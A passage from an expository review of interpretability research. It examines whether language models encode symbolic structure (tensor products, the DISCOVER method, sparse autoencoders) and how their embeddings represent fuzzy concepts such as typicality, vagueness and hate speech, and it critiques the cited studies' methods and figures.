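The arithmetic also works when a filler is a blend of concepts. Suppose the subject is (0.8, 0.2), a blend of "cats" and "dogs", and the object is "dogs" as before. The subject's grid has the rows (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0), so the sum has the rows (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 1). Multiplying the sum by the subject role gives 0.8×1 + 0×0 = 0.8 and 0.2×1 + 1×0 = 0.2, which is the original blend. Multiplying it by the object role still gives (0, 1), a pure "dogs".

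A code can therefore specify exactly who did what while representing their traits by degree. For example, a model could attach cruelty to the boy at a strength of 0.8 and to the vet at 0.1. The arithmetic does not determine whether 0.8 means a high chance that the boy was cruel or a fairly high degree of cruelty. McCoy and colleagues also describe codes that spread a filler over several roles, which might suit a character who is partly the culprit and partly a victim.

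So symbols and fuzzy concepts are compatible in principle. It is an empirical question whether trained networks use such a code, and whether they use it for graded contents.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

In August 2026, Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky published a test of whether ordinary networks learn tensor products when nothing in their design favours them. Their method, DISCOVER, begins with a hypothesis about the fillers and roles in an input. The researchers then fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's output matches the network's own vectors as closely as possible. They substitute that output for the network's vectors on new examples and count how often the network still produces the right answer.

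They first tried it on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters, using four kinds of network for each task. With roles that gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the substituted vectors led to the correct output in over 99% of cases for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and in 97.3% for the other. Roles that ignored position failed. When the researchers instead trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, a code without positions worked fairly well. This control suggests that the method does not find structure everywhere.

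The results suggest that the equation doesn't fit simply because it has many adjustable numbers. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles, but it did worse in every condition than the scheme based on positions, which had 21.

### Seven language models

The researchers then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. In each model they took the activation vector at the full stop after a sentence or list, since this is the first position where the vector can contain information about the whole sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the words from that vector alone. This network was always correct on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Its word-for-word accuracy was typically above 85% on lists of nouns and above 50% on sentences with more varied grammar.

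With vectors from the equation, the same reconstruction network did about as well on lists as it had with the model's own vectors, and it was again perfect on simple sentences. It did better on the more varied sentences, where its accuracy rose from 71% to 96% at the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b. McCoy and colleagues take this as support for limitivism. They think the model's vectors have an imperfect symbolic structure, the reconstruction network learns to rely on it, and the equation supplies a cleaner version.

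That explanation is plausible, but the equation also takes the correct words and their positions as input, so it can restore information that the model's vector has blurred or lost. The improvement is evidence about the format that the reconstruction network relies on, but it doesn't measure how much the model retained.

A more basic problem with this evidence is that the reconstruction network was new, so its success does not show that the language models themselves use the structure.

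### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

To close that gap, the researchers tested GPT-OSS-20b, the smaller relative of the model discussed earlier, on six tasks. They studied only one model because the experiments took over 3,000 hours on high-end chips.

| Domain | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Evaluate an expression | 7 + −6 × 3 |
| Logic | Choose the first valid conclusion | From "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters" |
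| Code | Predict the output of a function | Add "Q" to the front of a list |
| Language | Make a sentence passive | "The spy helped the poet" |
| Language | Change past tense to present | "The detective recognized the author" |
| Language | Turn a statement into a question | "The professor would visit the musician" |

This time the equation replaced the model's vectors at every layer and at every position where the input varied between examples. The fixed instructions kept their original vectors. With roles specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object", the model's accuracy stayed very close to normal, with the largest gap, 2.36%, in arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 76% on the logic task, 94% on passives and above 96% on the rest.

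Roles that described only the token at each position did worse than roles that also described all the tokens before it. This suggests that the vector at "poet" in "The spy helped the poet" encodes information about the spy and the helping as well as the poet.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

Replacing whole vectors shows that the equation contains enough information for the task. It does not show that the model responds to the separate parts. For that, the researchers edited one part at a time. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they can subtract the contribution of "clever" as an adjective on the subject and add the contribution of "clever" as an adjective on the object:

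new vector = old vector − (clever, subject adjective) + (clever, object adjective)

The model should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The edit may change every number in the vector, but only by the amounts the equation predicts for the move. Later positions also contain information about "clever", so the researchers make the corresponding edit at each of them.

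Across 31 kinds of edit to GPT-OSS-20b, the output changed as intended in 90.3% of cases on average. In arithmetic, for example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. In the tense task, moving an adjective worked in 98% of cases and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. These results are the best answer to the objection about parts, because the model responds separately to the contribution of "clever" even though that contribution is spread across the whole vector.

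The edits also showed where the model keeps different kinds of information. Changing the vector at a word was usually enough to replace that word with another. Moving a word to a different role succeeded much less often unless the researchers also changed the later vectors.

An adjective that changes its grammatical role usually changes its place in the word order as well, so an edit might work by altering only the order. To separate the two, the researchers compared pairs of edits like these:

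- In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", move "popular" to the librarian.
- In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", move "popular" to the librarian.

Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but they make different grammatical changes. If the model tracked only word order, each edit would still work when swapped for the other. For these sentences, the matching edits always worked and the swapped ones never did. The difference was much smaller for some sentences with relative clauses. In the worst case, the swapped edits succeeded 39% and 61% of the time, so the model's roles probably depend on both grammar and word order.

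### Combinations the equation had not seen

DISCOVER could fit a network that has no systematic combinations. If the network had an unrelated vector for each pair, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object", it could learn those vectors one by one. The researchers confirmed this with a network they had built this way. The equation worked well on the pairs it was fitted to but failed completely on new ones.

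They therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the equation to the other networks. For instance, "scientist" might appear in the examples but never as the subject. If "scientist" and "subject" each contribute in a regular way, the equation should still predict the vector for a sentence with a scientist as its subject. The researchers compared the results with a demanding baseline that gets all the familiar pairs right and assigns the leftover words to the leftover places at random. With n unseen pairs, its accuracy is 1/n!, or one in six for three pairs.

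The equation beat the baseline for almost every network. On the examples the researchers used to tune the method, with two unseen pairs in each, accuracy was 94% for the logic task and about 100% for the code and language tasks, but only 43% for arithmetic, below the 50% baseline. One of the small letter networks also failed, as did the first layer of some of the seven language models.

These successes often depended on a penalty that discouraged the equation from using more dimensions than it needed. On the hardest tuning examples from three of the language models, accuracy was zero without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The penalty seems legitimate because it is meant to stop the equation from learning each pair separately, but the need for it means that a good fit alone does not guarantee the regularity.

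The combinations in these tests were new to the equation but not necessarily to the language model, which could have seen scientists as the subject of a sentence thousands of times in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn set a harder requirement, that a system handle a combination because it already understands the parts. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks are often bad at this. In one experiment from 2020, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. A network might learn a systematic code for the combinations in its training data but have no reliable way to extend it to others. The evidence therefore supports the second condition for a symbol well for familiar combinations, but less well for new ones.

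### Why these results do not test fuzzy concepts

All these experiments used contents that were either fully present or fully absent. For example, a list either contains the letter Q or doesn't, and "clever" describes either the doctor or the lawyer. McCoy and colleagues chose such cases deliberately, to study how a network represents a structure without having to guess which contents are there. A simple program could do each task perfectly, as they also point out, but nobody can write such a program to decide whether a joke was cruel.

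The fillers in these experiments were words, letters and numbers from the input. The edit to "the clever doctor" moves the word "clever", so it shows that the model has something like an internal symbol for that word. None of the experiments involved a filler that the model had to infer. For example, a story about a boy who pulls the wings off a fly may never contain the word "cruel", so the model would have to infer cruelty from the events and then attach it to the boy.

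DISCOVER also requires researchers to specify the roles in advance. Centuries of work on grammar provide good candidates for the roles in a sentence. For cruelty, researchers might try "the one who causes harm", "the one who suffers" and "the reason". A poor fit could mean either that the model has no such structure or that the researchers chose the wrong roles.

The equation also leaves some of the variation in the vectors unexplained. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It captured over 90% of the variation in models that specialize in turning text into vectors and over 60% in three language models, so up to two-fifths of the variation in the language models may lie outside the equation. Some of this may be noise. McCoy and colleagues suggest that departures from exact symbols might instead help networks combine rule-like processing with fuzzy,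 statistical processing. If so, the unexplained variation could matter a great deal for concepts like cruelty. They propose extending DISCOVER to graded fillers, which would be a more direct test.

### Sparse autoencoders as a special case

Zhang and McCoy argue that tensor products explain why several familiar interpretability methods work. A linear probe that identifies the subject of a sentence, for example, does the same job as multiplying by the subject role in the calculation above. They also derive sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the same structure, and some that they built directly from the fitted equation performed about as well as SAEs trained in the usual way.

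In the equation, once W has acted on each grid, the activation vector is a sum of one direction for each filler-role pair, plus a constant. An SAE is trained to find this kind of sum, so it could assign one latent to "actor as subject" and another to "actor as object". Zhang and McCoy's sentences use 77 occupations, each of which can be the subject or the object, and five verbs. With one latent per pair, an SAE would need 159 latents, while the tensor product needs 82 fillers and three roles.

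Both descriptions can be accurate, but the list of latents doesn't show how its entries are related, for example that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a filler. An SAE may therefore list combinations without showing how the network forms them. Similarly, someone searching for a single cruelty latent might find separate ones for cruel people, cruel acts and cruel remarks.

### Grammatical number

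*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, the SAE study of Pythia-70m, looked at grammatical number, which is more abstract than a word. English speakers say "the man in the park is" but "the men in the park are", so a model has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. The study found latents for plural nouns and for producing a plural verb. Removing them from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones.

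The corresponding latents for the singular were less effective. The study concludes that the model marks the plural and treats the singular mainly as the absence of that mark. It reports similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. A model can thus distinguish two concepts while having a strong symbol for only one. It might similarly have a marker for cruelty but none for ordinary decency.

Even this simple distinction was spread across several latents. One responded mainly to plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another affected the verb only when other words came between it and the subject. Several more activated on plural nouns but had no effect on the verb. The first condition for a symbol, that the same state recurs for the same content, therefore holds here only for a group of related latents.

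For the fourth condition, an intervention can show that a state can change behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it that way. One latent strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers set it to a high value by hand, but in sentences such as "The man that the dogs see", it normally tracked the dogs and played no part in making the later verb agree with "man". The researchers therefore also checked, without intervening, whether a latent took clearly different values in singular and plural contexts.

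### What symbols are still needed for

Griffiths and colleagues draw on vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. For example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while their muscles and feathers explain how they do it. Similarly, arithmetic defines which sum is correct, however a person or machine works it out.

They argue that symbols are still needed to describe the problem. Language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, and the networks that handle them well have learned from data those systems produced. But good performance is no longer strong evidence that a network's procedure for solving the problem is symbolic, because networks with no built-in symbols now show much of the behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn relied on as evidence. Anyone who claims the procedure is symbolic needs new evidence,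 such as a demonstration of how a network implements a symbolic system.

DISCOVER provides some of that evidence, since it tests a network's internal vectors directly. It does not explain how the network produces or processes those vectors, and it cannot distinguish tensor products from several related codes that also bind contents to roles. Independent checks would also help, because McCoy is an author of all three papers on symbols discussed here and Smolensky helped test his own proposal.

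## What makes a human concept fuzzy, and whether models represent the fuzziness

"Bird", "bald", "game" and "hate speech" are all fuzzy concepts, but for different reasons. A penguin is an unusual bird but certainly a bird, while a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. A model could represent one kind of fuzziness well and miss another, so an experiment on "bird" is only weak evidence about how the model represents "hate speech". Symbolic codes can in principle hold graded contents, but it is harder to establish whether trained models hold the right ones, partly because different ways of measuring the same model give very different results.

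### Five kinds of fuzziness

A concept can be fuzzy in at least five ways:

- Its members can differ in typicality. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, although both are fully birds.
- It can have borderline cases, in which even someone who knows all the relevant facts cannot say whether it applies. An exact count of a man's hairs may not settle whether he is bald.
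- Its members can have a family resemblance, which means that they share many overlapping similarities but no single property that makes them all members. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". Chess has a winner and football has a ball, but a child skipping rope alone needs neither.
- People can contest its boundary. Two people can read the same tweet, agree on what it means and firmly disagree about whether it is hate speech.
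- It can be hard to define, so that people apply it well but cannot state a rule for it.

A fuzzy concept may be hard to define, have borderline cases, have some examples that seem better than others, or be disputed. These properties often occur together, but a concept can have some without the others. Cruelty is hard to define and has borderline cases, and people also argue about whether hunting is cruel. "Bald" is easy to define, roughly as having little or no hair on the head, but it still has borderline cases. Most people recognize their mother's face instantly but could not explain how, and they are hardly ever unsure whether a face is hers. Someone might find 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although both are equally odd.

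### Uncertainty and ambiguous words

An observer may not know whether a man wearing a hat is bald, but will find out when he takes it off. This is uncertainty, a lack of information about the case. If the man turns out to have thinning hair, the observer has all the information and may still hesitate to call him bald.

People can also be uncertain about sharp concepts. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that 91 is prime, but 91 is 7 × 13 and so definitely not prime. A model could likewise have a graded state for "prime" that records its confidence, even though the concept is sharp.

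An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings. "Bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. A model given only the word "bat" might produce a vector somewhere between the two, but that vector would not represent a thing that is half animal and half equipment.

A halfway reading from a model could therefore have several causes, and adding information can help tell them apart. If a full description of the man's scalp moves the reading for "bald" to one end, the model was probably uncertain. If a mention of a cave moves the vector for "bat" towards those for animals, the word was ambiguous. If the reading stays in the middle even with a full description, a borderline case is more likely, especially if people also hesitate over the same man.

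### What a degree of baldness could mean

Borderline cases give rise to an old puzzle, the sorites paradox. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with height. A person one millimetre shorter than a tall person seems to be tall too. But if someone 2.5 metres tall counts as tall, applying this principle 2,490 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a person ten millimetres high is tall, even though no single step looks wrong.

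Kenneweg and colleagues describe several responses. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the epistemic theory, on which "tall" has a sharp boundary, so one of the steps is false, but nobody knows which. On supervaluationism, which Kit Fine proposed, there are different places to draw a sharp boundary, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true for all of them. In Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy set theory, a person can belong to the set of tall people to a degree, such as 0.8, and the degree falls slightly with every step.

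Suppose a model has a state with the value 0.5 for a man with thinning hair. On Zadeh's theory, this could mean that he is bald to degree 0.5. On the epistemic theory, it could be the probability that he falls on the bald side of an unknown line. The two readings give different results when the model combines the number with others. Zadeh's usual rule for "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, so "he is bald and he is not bald" is true to degree 0.5. On the epistemic theory, the same sentence has probability 0, because he cannot be on both sides of the line. To find out what the number means, a researcher would have to study how later layers combine it with others, as well as how it varies with the amount of hair.

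Kenneweg and colleagues fitted a formula to people's use of vague words for time, such as "just" and "recently". For each of six events, 100 native English speakers rated how well such words applied after seven different lengths of time. The formula has two steps:

x = Φ(t/σ)

applicability = exp(−(x − μ)² / (2s²))

Here t is the time since the event, σ is a time scale for that kind of event, and μ and s are parameters for the word. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5. For "just", the best fit was μ = 0.48 and s = 0.04. The time scale σ was 935 minutes for brushing one's teeth and about 219 days for a birthday.

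With these values, "just" applies to degree 0.86 to a birthday one day ago, 0.52 to teeth brushed an hour ago, and nearly 0 to teeth brushed a day ago. The formula matched the ratings about as well as a separate curve for each of the 24 word-event pairs, using 14 fitted numbers instead of 48. This is encouraging for the idea of fuzzy symbols because "just" can contribute one stable, vague meaning while the event determines where the blurred boundary falls.

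The fit does not support one theory of vagueness over another. Kenneweg and colleagues adopt the epistemic theory and interpret the result as a probability, but they take the bell-shaped formula from work on prototypes, where it measures similarity to a best example.

### A sharp symbol for a vague concept

A discrete symbol may seem unable to represent a fuzzy concept like baldness, because an internal state that is either on or off would apparently have to divide men into bald and not bald at an exact number of hairs.

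A discrete symbol can have a vague meaning. The word "bald", for example, either appears on a page or does not, but its meaning is still vague. The objection that discrete symbols cannot encode fuzzy concepts confuses a property of the symbol with a property of what it stands for.

A defender of the objection could reply that the word is vague only because people apply it readily to some men, hesitantly to others, and differently on different occasions, while a state inside a network has no community of speakers. But the state is also used in a sense, because certain inputs turn it on and later layers respond to it. The same head of hair might turn the state on in a story about a wig shop but not in one about a monastery, and later layers might combine the state with other evidence.

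Still, the objection is right that a single on-off state cannot record how close a case is to the borderline. A model that needs this information must store it elsewhere, such as in a graded state or in a second marker for borderline cases.

### Directions, prototypes and curves

If a model does store degrees, it could do so in several ways. The simplest is a direction, where the reading rises steadily as the activation vector moves along it. Another is a prototype, a point that represents the best example, where the reading falls with distance from that point. A common formula for this is

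membership = exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance from the prototype. Distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 give 0.88, 0.32 and 0.04.

The next table compares the two codes on a single axis with the best example at position 3.

| Position | Reading from the direction | Distance from the prototype | Membership from the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
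| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.04 |

Both readings rise up to position 3, so it would be hard to distinguish them by sampling only this range. Past position 3, the direction keeps rising while membership falls. Different concepts suit different codes. A direction suits "tall", since extra height never makes a person less tall. "Lukewarm" is better suited to a prototype because water can be too warm to count as lukewarm.

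Steering should also have different effects under the two codes. If a researcher pushes the activation vector further and further along the axis, the descriptions should become ever more lukewarm if "lukewarm" is a direction, but should pass through lukewarm and become hot if it is a prototype. In practice, the results are harder to interpret because very strong steering can also damage the text in ways unrelated to the concept.

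The contrast disappears if all the vectors have the same length. For an activation vector h and a prototype p, the squared distance is

d² = |h|² + |p|² − 2(h·p)

where |h| and |p| are the lengths and h·p is the dot product. If the lengths are fixed, distance depends only on the dot product, which is exactly what a direction measures. The two codes then rank every case in the same order, and no vector can go past the best example. Many language models rescale their vectors to roughly a standard length before each step, so a direction and a prototype may be closer to each other in a real model than on a single axis.

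Calling the formula's value "membership" is also misleading, because it more plausibly measures typicality. A penguin at distance 1.5 from the bird prototype would get a value of 0.32, even though it is fully a bird. A model could use the same prototype for both typicality and membership if it also had a cut-off. With a cut-off at distance 2, the penguin would be an atypical bird and a bat at 2.5 would not be a bird. For "bald", the cut-off itself would have to be blurred.

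Some concepts fit neither code. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which lets Sunday be next to both Saturday and Monday. A straight line can't do this and keep the other days in order. "Around the weekend" could be a stretch of the circle with blurred ends. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, and the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is about 0.8 from the nearest day. A researcher who steered the model along that line might therefore produce a vector that doesn't represent any day.

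Family resemblance raises a similar difficulty. The average of chess, football and skipping may not resemble any game, so a single prototype may represent "game" poorly. A model might instead use several prototypes, or compare each new activity with many remembered examples.

### Typicality in more than 40 models

Researchers have tested typicality more than the other kinds of fuzziness, because psychologists have collected ratings of it since the 1970s. An orange, for example, is a more typical fruit than a squash. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined three classic sets of ratings, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

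Shani and colleagues compared the ratings with two kinds of vector from over 40 models of up to 72 billion parameters. A static embedding comes from the embedding matrix, before any layer has processed the word. A contextual embedding comes from a later layer, after the model has read a sentence such as "This is a robin."

They first tested whether the vectors fall into human categories. They grouped the vectors using k-means, an algorithm that places each vector in the cluster whose average is nearest, and compared the clusters with the categories people use. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.45 with static embeddings and about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size.

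For typicality, they measured the cosine similarity between each item's vector and its category's vector, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They then checked whether more typical items had higher similarities. A rank correlation of 1 means the model and the people put the items in the same order, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. With static embeddings, most models scored below 0.2, but Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.35 to 0.44.

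Shani and colleagues report that the correlations are systematically weaker still for contextual embeddings, and conclude that the layers best at separating categories preserve little of the structure inside each category. Their detailed results are more mixed. Across 30 language models and three sets of ratings, the contextual correlation is lower in 54 of 90 comparisons and higher in 33. On one set, the correlation falls from 0.38 to −0.12 for BERT-large but rises from −0.06 to 0.33 for Microsoft's Phi-2. They also took each contextual embedding from the layer that best separated categories, and typicality may be easier to detect in another layer.

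The exact figures may be unreliable because the main text and the detailed results disagree in two places. The main text describes comparing each item with the name of its category, but the captions of the detailed results describe comparing it with the average of the category's items. The text also reports an average of about 0.45 for category agreement with static embeddings, but the detailed scores are all below 0.30. These discrepancies do not account for the weak correlations, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences between models.

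Shani and colleagues think the gap arises because models compress information aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning. Their evidence is that the models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories on a measure that adds two quantities, where lower is better. The first is the number of bits of information that a category gives about which item is in question. If eight items fall into two groups of four, for example, knowing an item's group narrows eight possibilities to four, which is one bit. The second is the spread of the vectors within each group.

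This comparison favours the models' clusters because the k-means algorithm is designed to minimize the spread within clusters, which is one of the two penalties in the score. People formed the category "furniture" for other purposes. The clusters could score better even if the vectors reflected human concepts quite well, so the result is weak evidence about how models and people differ.

### A different verdict on the same model

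In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement between models and people. They worked mainly with Llama 3 70B, which Shani and colleagues also tested. They gave the model some descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They then took the vector at the point where the model was about to produce the word ("moon"). With 24 examples in the prompt, the model found the right word 89% of the time.

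Xu and colleagues tested these vectors on 962 concepts in 23 categories, such as animals and food. They averaged the vectors in each category, leaving out the concept they were testing, and assigned that concept to the category with the nearest average. This method classified 90.6% of concepts correctly, compared with 77.9% for a standard set of fixed word vectors. Assigning each concept to the category of its nearest neighbour worked about as well, so the experiment does not show that the model uses prototypes.

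They also tested graded features, such as the size of animals. They gave the model an ant and a whale as extremes and asked it to rate other animals. Subtracting the vector for the ant from the vector for the whale gave a direction for size, so they could compare the other animals' positions along it with human ratings. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation was 0.817. The model did worst on the age of clothing.

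For the same model, Shani and colleagues reported typicality correlations of about 0.15 with static embeddings and between −0.11 and 0.05 with contextual ones. The two groups measured different things, since a whale's size is not a measure of how good an example of an animal it is. But if the model's vectors were as crude as the low correlations suggest, it would be unlikely to do so well on size, speed and danger.

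A likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues read the vector after asking about the feature, when the model had already placed the animal on the scale and was about to give a rating. Shani and colleagues looked for typicality in vectors computed without any question about typicality. The information may therefore be implicit in the model's general representation of an animal and become explicit only when a task requires it. Xu and colleagues note that models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

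The result also depends on whether each bird's vector is compared with the average of these vectors or with the vector for the word "bird". Suppose that in two dimensions the vector for "robin" points at 0 degrees, "sparrow" at 10 and "penguin" at 50. Their average points at about 20 degrees. The vector for "bird" might point at 60 degrees, because people use the word in different sentences from the names of particular birds. "Penguin" would then be the farthest of the three from the average but the closest to "bird".

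| Item | Similarity to the average of the three | Similarity to the word "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Sparrow | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Penguin | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The penguin is the least typical of the three when compared with the average, but the most typical when compared with the category's name. A low correlation with the name could mean that the model has no typicality structure, or only that its vector for the name is not at the centre of the category.

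A third approach examines the model's behaviour rather than its vectors. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses. They treated the kind that came to mind most readily as the most typical. They then gave language models pairs of Italian sentences, such as the equivalents of "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" and "a shot glass is a type of glass", and checked which one the model gave a higher probability.

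Random guessing would be right half the time. The best model was right in 73% of cases for categories where people had produced at most five common examples, but the best result for categories with more than ten was 61%. Models were usually more accurate when one kind came to people's minds much more readily than the other. This is consistent with models being sensitive to typicality, but only weakly. The measure is also imperfect, since a sentence can be more probable just because it contains more common words, and the kind of dog people recall first may not be the one they would rate as most typical.

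Pedrotti and colleagues also summarize earlier work, whose results vary with the method. In one study, fixed word vectors accounted poorly for human ratings. In another, models' responses to statements such as "football is a sport" correlated with human ratings at 0.24 to 0.41. When researchers asked ChatGPT for typicality ratings directly, its answers were comparable to people's, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64. Published ratings may have been in a chatbot's training data, so asking it directly is not a pure test of its concepts either. The Italian data avoid this problem because they were unpublished at the time of the test.

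Together, these studies make it likely that language models contain information about typicality. They also count against the idea that a model always stores typicality as the distance between two word vectors, where a simple method could read it. However, the comparison is indirect because the studies also differ in their models, items and language.

### Hate speech and average distances

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, examined a concept with a contested boundary. They took 100 texts from each of several classes, ran them through GPT-OSS-20b and BERT-large, and averaged the final layer's vectors for each text. They then divided the average distance between texts from different classes by the average distance between texts from the same class. A ratio of 1 means that texts from different classes are no further apart than texts from the same one.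 These are the ratios for cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity:

| Pair of classes | GPT-OSS-20b | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation broadly follows how distinct people find the concepts. The hate speech result fits this, but BERT-large separates the two branches of computer science slightly more than it separates computer science from Shakespeare. The researchers also tested whether the vectors for the two groups of tweets spread out differently, and found a marginal difference in GPT-OSS-20b and no significant one in BERT-large. Adding an instruction to classify each tweet as hate speech or not did not help distinguish the two groups.

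They suggest that a classifier for hate speech may have to learn a boundary that the model's representations do not already contain. They also acknowledge that classification is still possible when separation is poor. Even a ratio near 1 is compatible with almost perfect classification.

To see why, suppose that each text is represented by 2,880 independent numbers, as many as in a GPT-OSS vector, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that hateful and non-hateful texts have the same average on every number except one, where their averages differ by 4.

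1. For two texts of the same class, the squared difference on each number averages 2. Over 2,880 numbers this adds up to 5,760, so a typical distance is √5,760, or about 75.9.
2. For two texts of different classes, the gap adds 4² = 16 to the squared distance. A typical distance is then √5,776, which is 76.
3. The ratio is 76 / 75.9, or about 1.001.
4. A classifier can ignore the other 2,879 numbers and put a threshold halfway between the two averages. The threshold is two standard deviations from each average, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

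The same calculation for vectors of other sizes shows how little the ratio has to do with the quality of the best classifier:

| Numbers in each vector | Typical distance within a class | Typical distance between classes | Ratio | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.24 | 97.7% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 1.04 | 97.7% |
| 2,880 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 1.001 | 97.7% |

*Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (Zhu, Duan and Li, 2026) gives a general formula for classes of this shape. If the averages are a distance Δ apart and the standard deviation is σ, the error rate is Φ(−Δ/(2σ)). With Δ = 4 and σ = 1, this is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The error rate does not depend on the number of dimensions, but each added dimension unrelated to hate speech brings the ratio closer to 1.

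These ratios use straight-line distance, while the results for the tweets use cosine distance. If the midpoint between the two classes lies at zero, the cosine ratio in the example with 2,880 numbers is about 1.003, even closer to 1 than the 1.012 for hate speech. The numbers in a real activation vector are not independent and do not all vary equally, so we can't tell from 1.012 whether a classifier would be excellent or useless.

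Ponde and colleagues did not train a probe, which is the obvious next step. It would need more data than they used. With 200 texts and 2,880 numbers per text, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new tweets would be informative. They also looked only at the final layer, and an earlier one might separate the classes better.

The choice of texts also affects the comparison. The computer science class contains textbook definitions of algorithms, and the Shakespeare class contains lines such as "Brevity is the soul of wit." These differ in topic, century and style, so a model could separate them without representing what computer science is. Ponde and colleagues took all the tweets from one collection, about the 2020 US presidential election, so that any separation would be due to hatefulness and not to topic or style. That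 is a good way to study hate speech, but the drop from about 1.4 to 1.01 therefore cannot be attributed to the fuzziness of the concept alone.

The labels are also a problem. The hate class combines annotations for hateful and offensive speech, and one of its tweets reads "Worship of dictator trump." Many readers would call that hostile but not hateful. If the classes mix different concepts, even a model that represented hate speech well would fail to separate the classes cleanly.

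### Categories that overlap

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the structure of a set of concepts from the topic and style of the texts, using posts from 28 Reddit communities, 17 of which concern mental health. Conditions such as anxiety and depression share some symptoms and differ in others, so their categories overlap much as Wittgenstein's games do. The researchers recorded which symptoms belong to which community and calculated how far apart each pair of communities should be. They compared these distances with those between the communities' average vectors in two models that turn text into vectors.

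Across the 17 mental health communities, the two sets of distances had a rank correlation of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.63 for the larger one. After the models were further trained to recognize which community a post came from, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.76. Topic accounted for part of the agreement. Across all 28 communities, controlling for topic lowered the smaller model's correlation before further training from 0.70 to 0.42. Controlling for broad emotional tone made almost no difference.

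The remaining correlation is fairly good evidence that a model's vectors can reflect graded relations between categories. It is not evidence about borderline cases, because the symptom list records only whether a symptom belongs to a community, and averages hide individual posts. Zhu and colleagues do define a measure for single posts, which is the post's distance to the nearest average of another community minus its distance to the average of its own. A value near zero means the post lies between two communities.

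Even that value is ambiguous. A post could lie between "anxiety" and "depression" because the condition it describes is borderline, or because the post is too short for anyone to tell. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need judgements from many people about each text, and versions of the text with more detail.

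## Whether an internal symbol keeps the same meaning

Asking how well an internal state matches a human concept makes sense only if the state's meaning is fairly stable. If a latent responds to anxiety in one community's posts and to exam timetables in another's, there is no single answer to how well it represents anxiety. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add a further difficulty because a second SAE trained on the same model often lacks many of the first one's latents. This might mean that the model's concepts are unstable, or only that there are several good ways to describe a stable model.

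### Four kinds of consistency

An internal symbol can be consistent in at least four ways, and each needs its own test:

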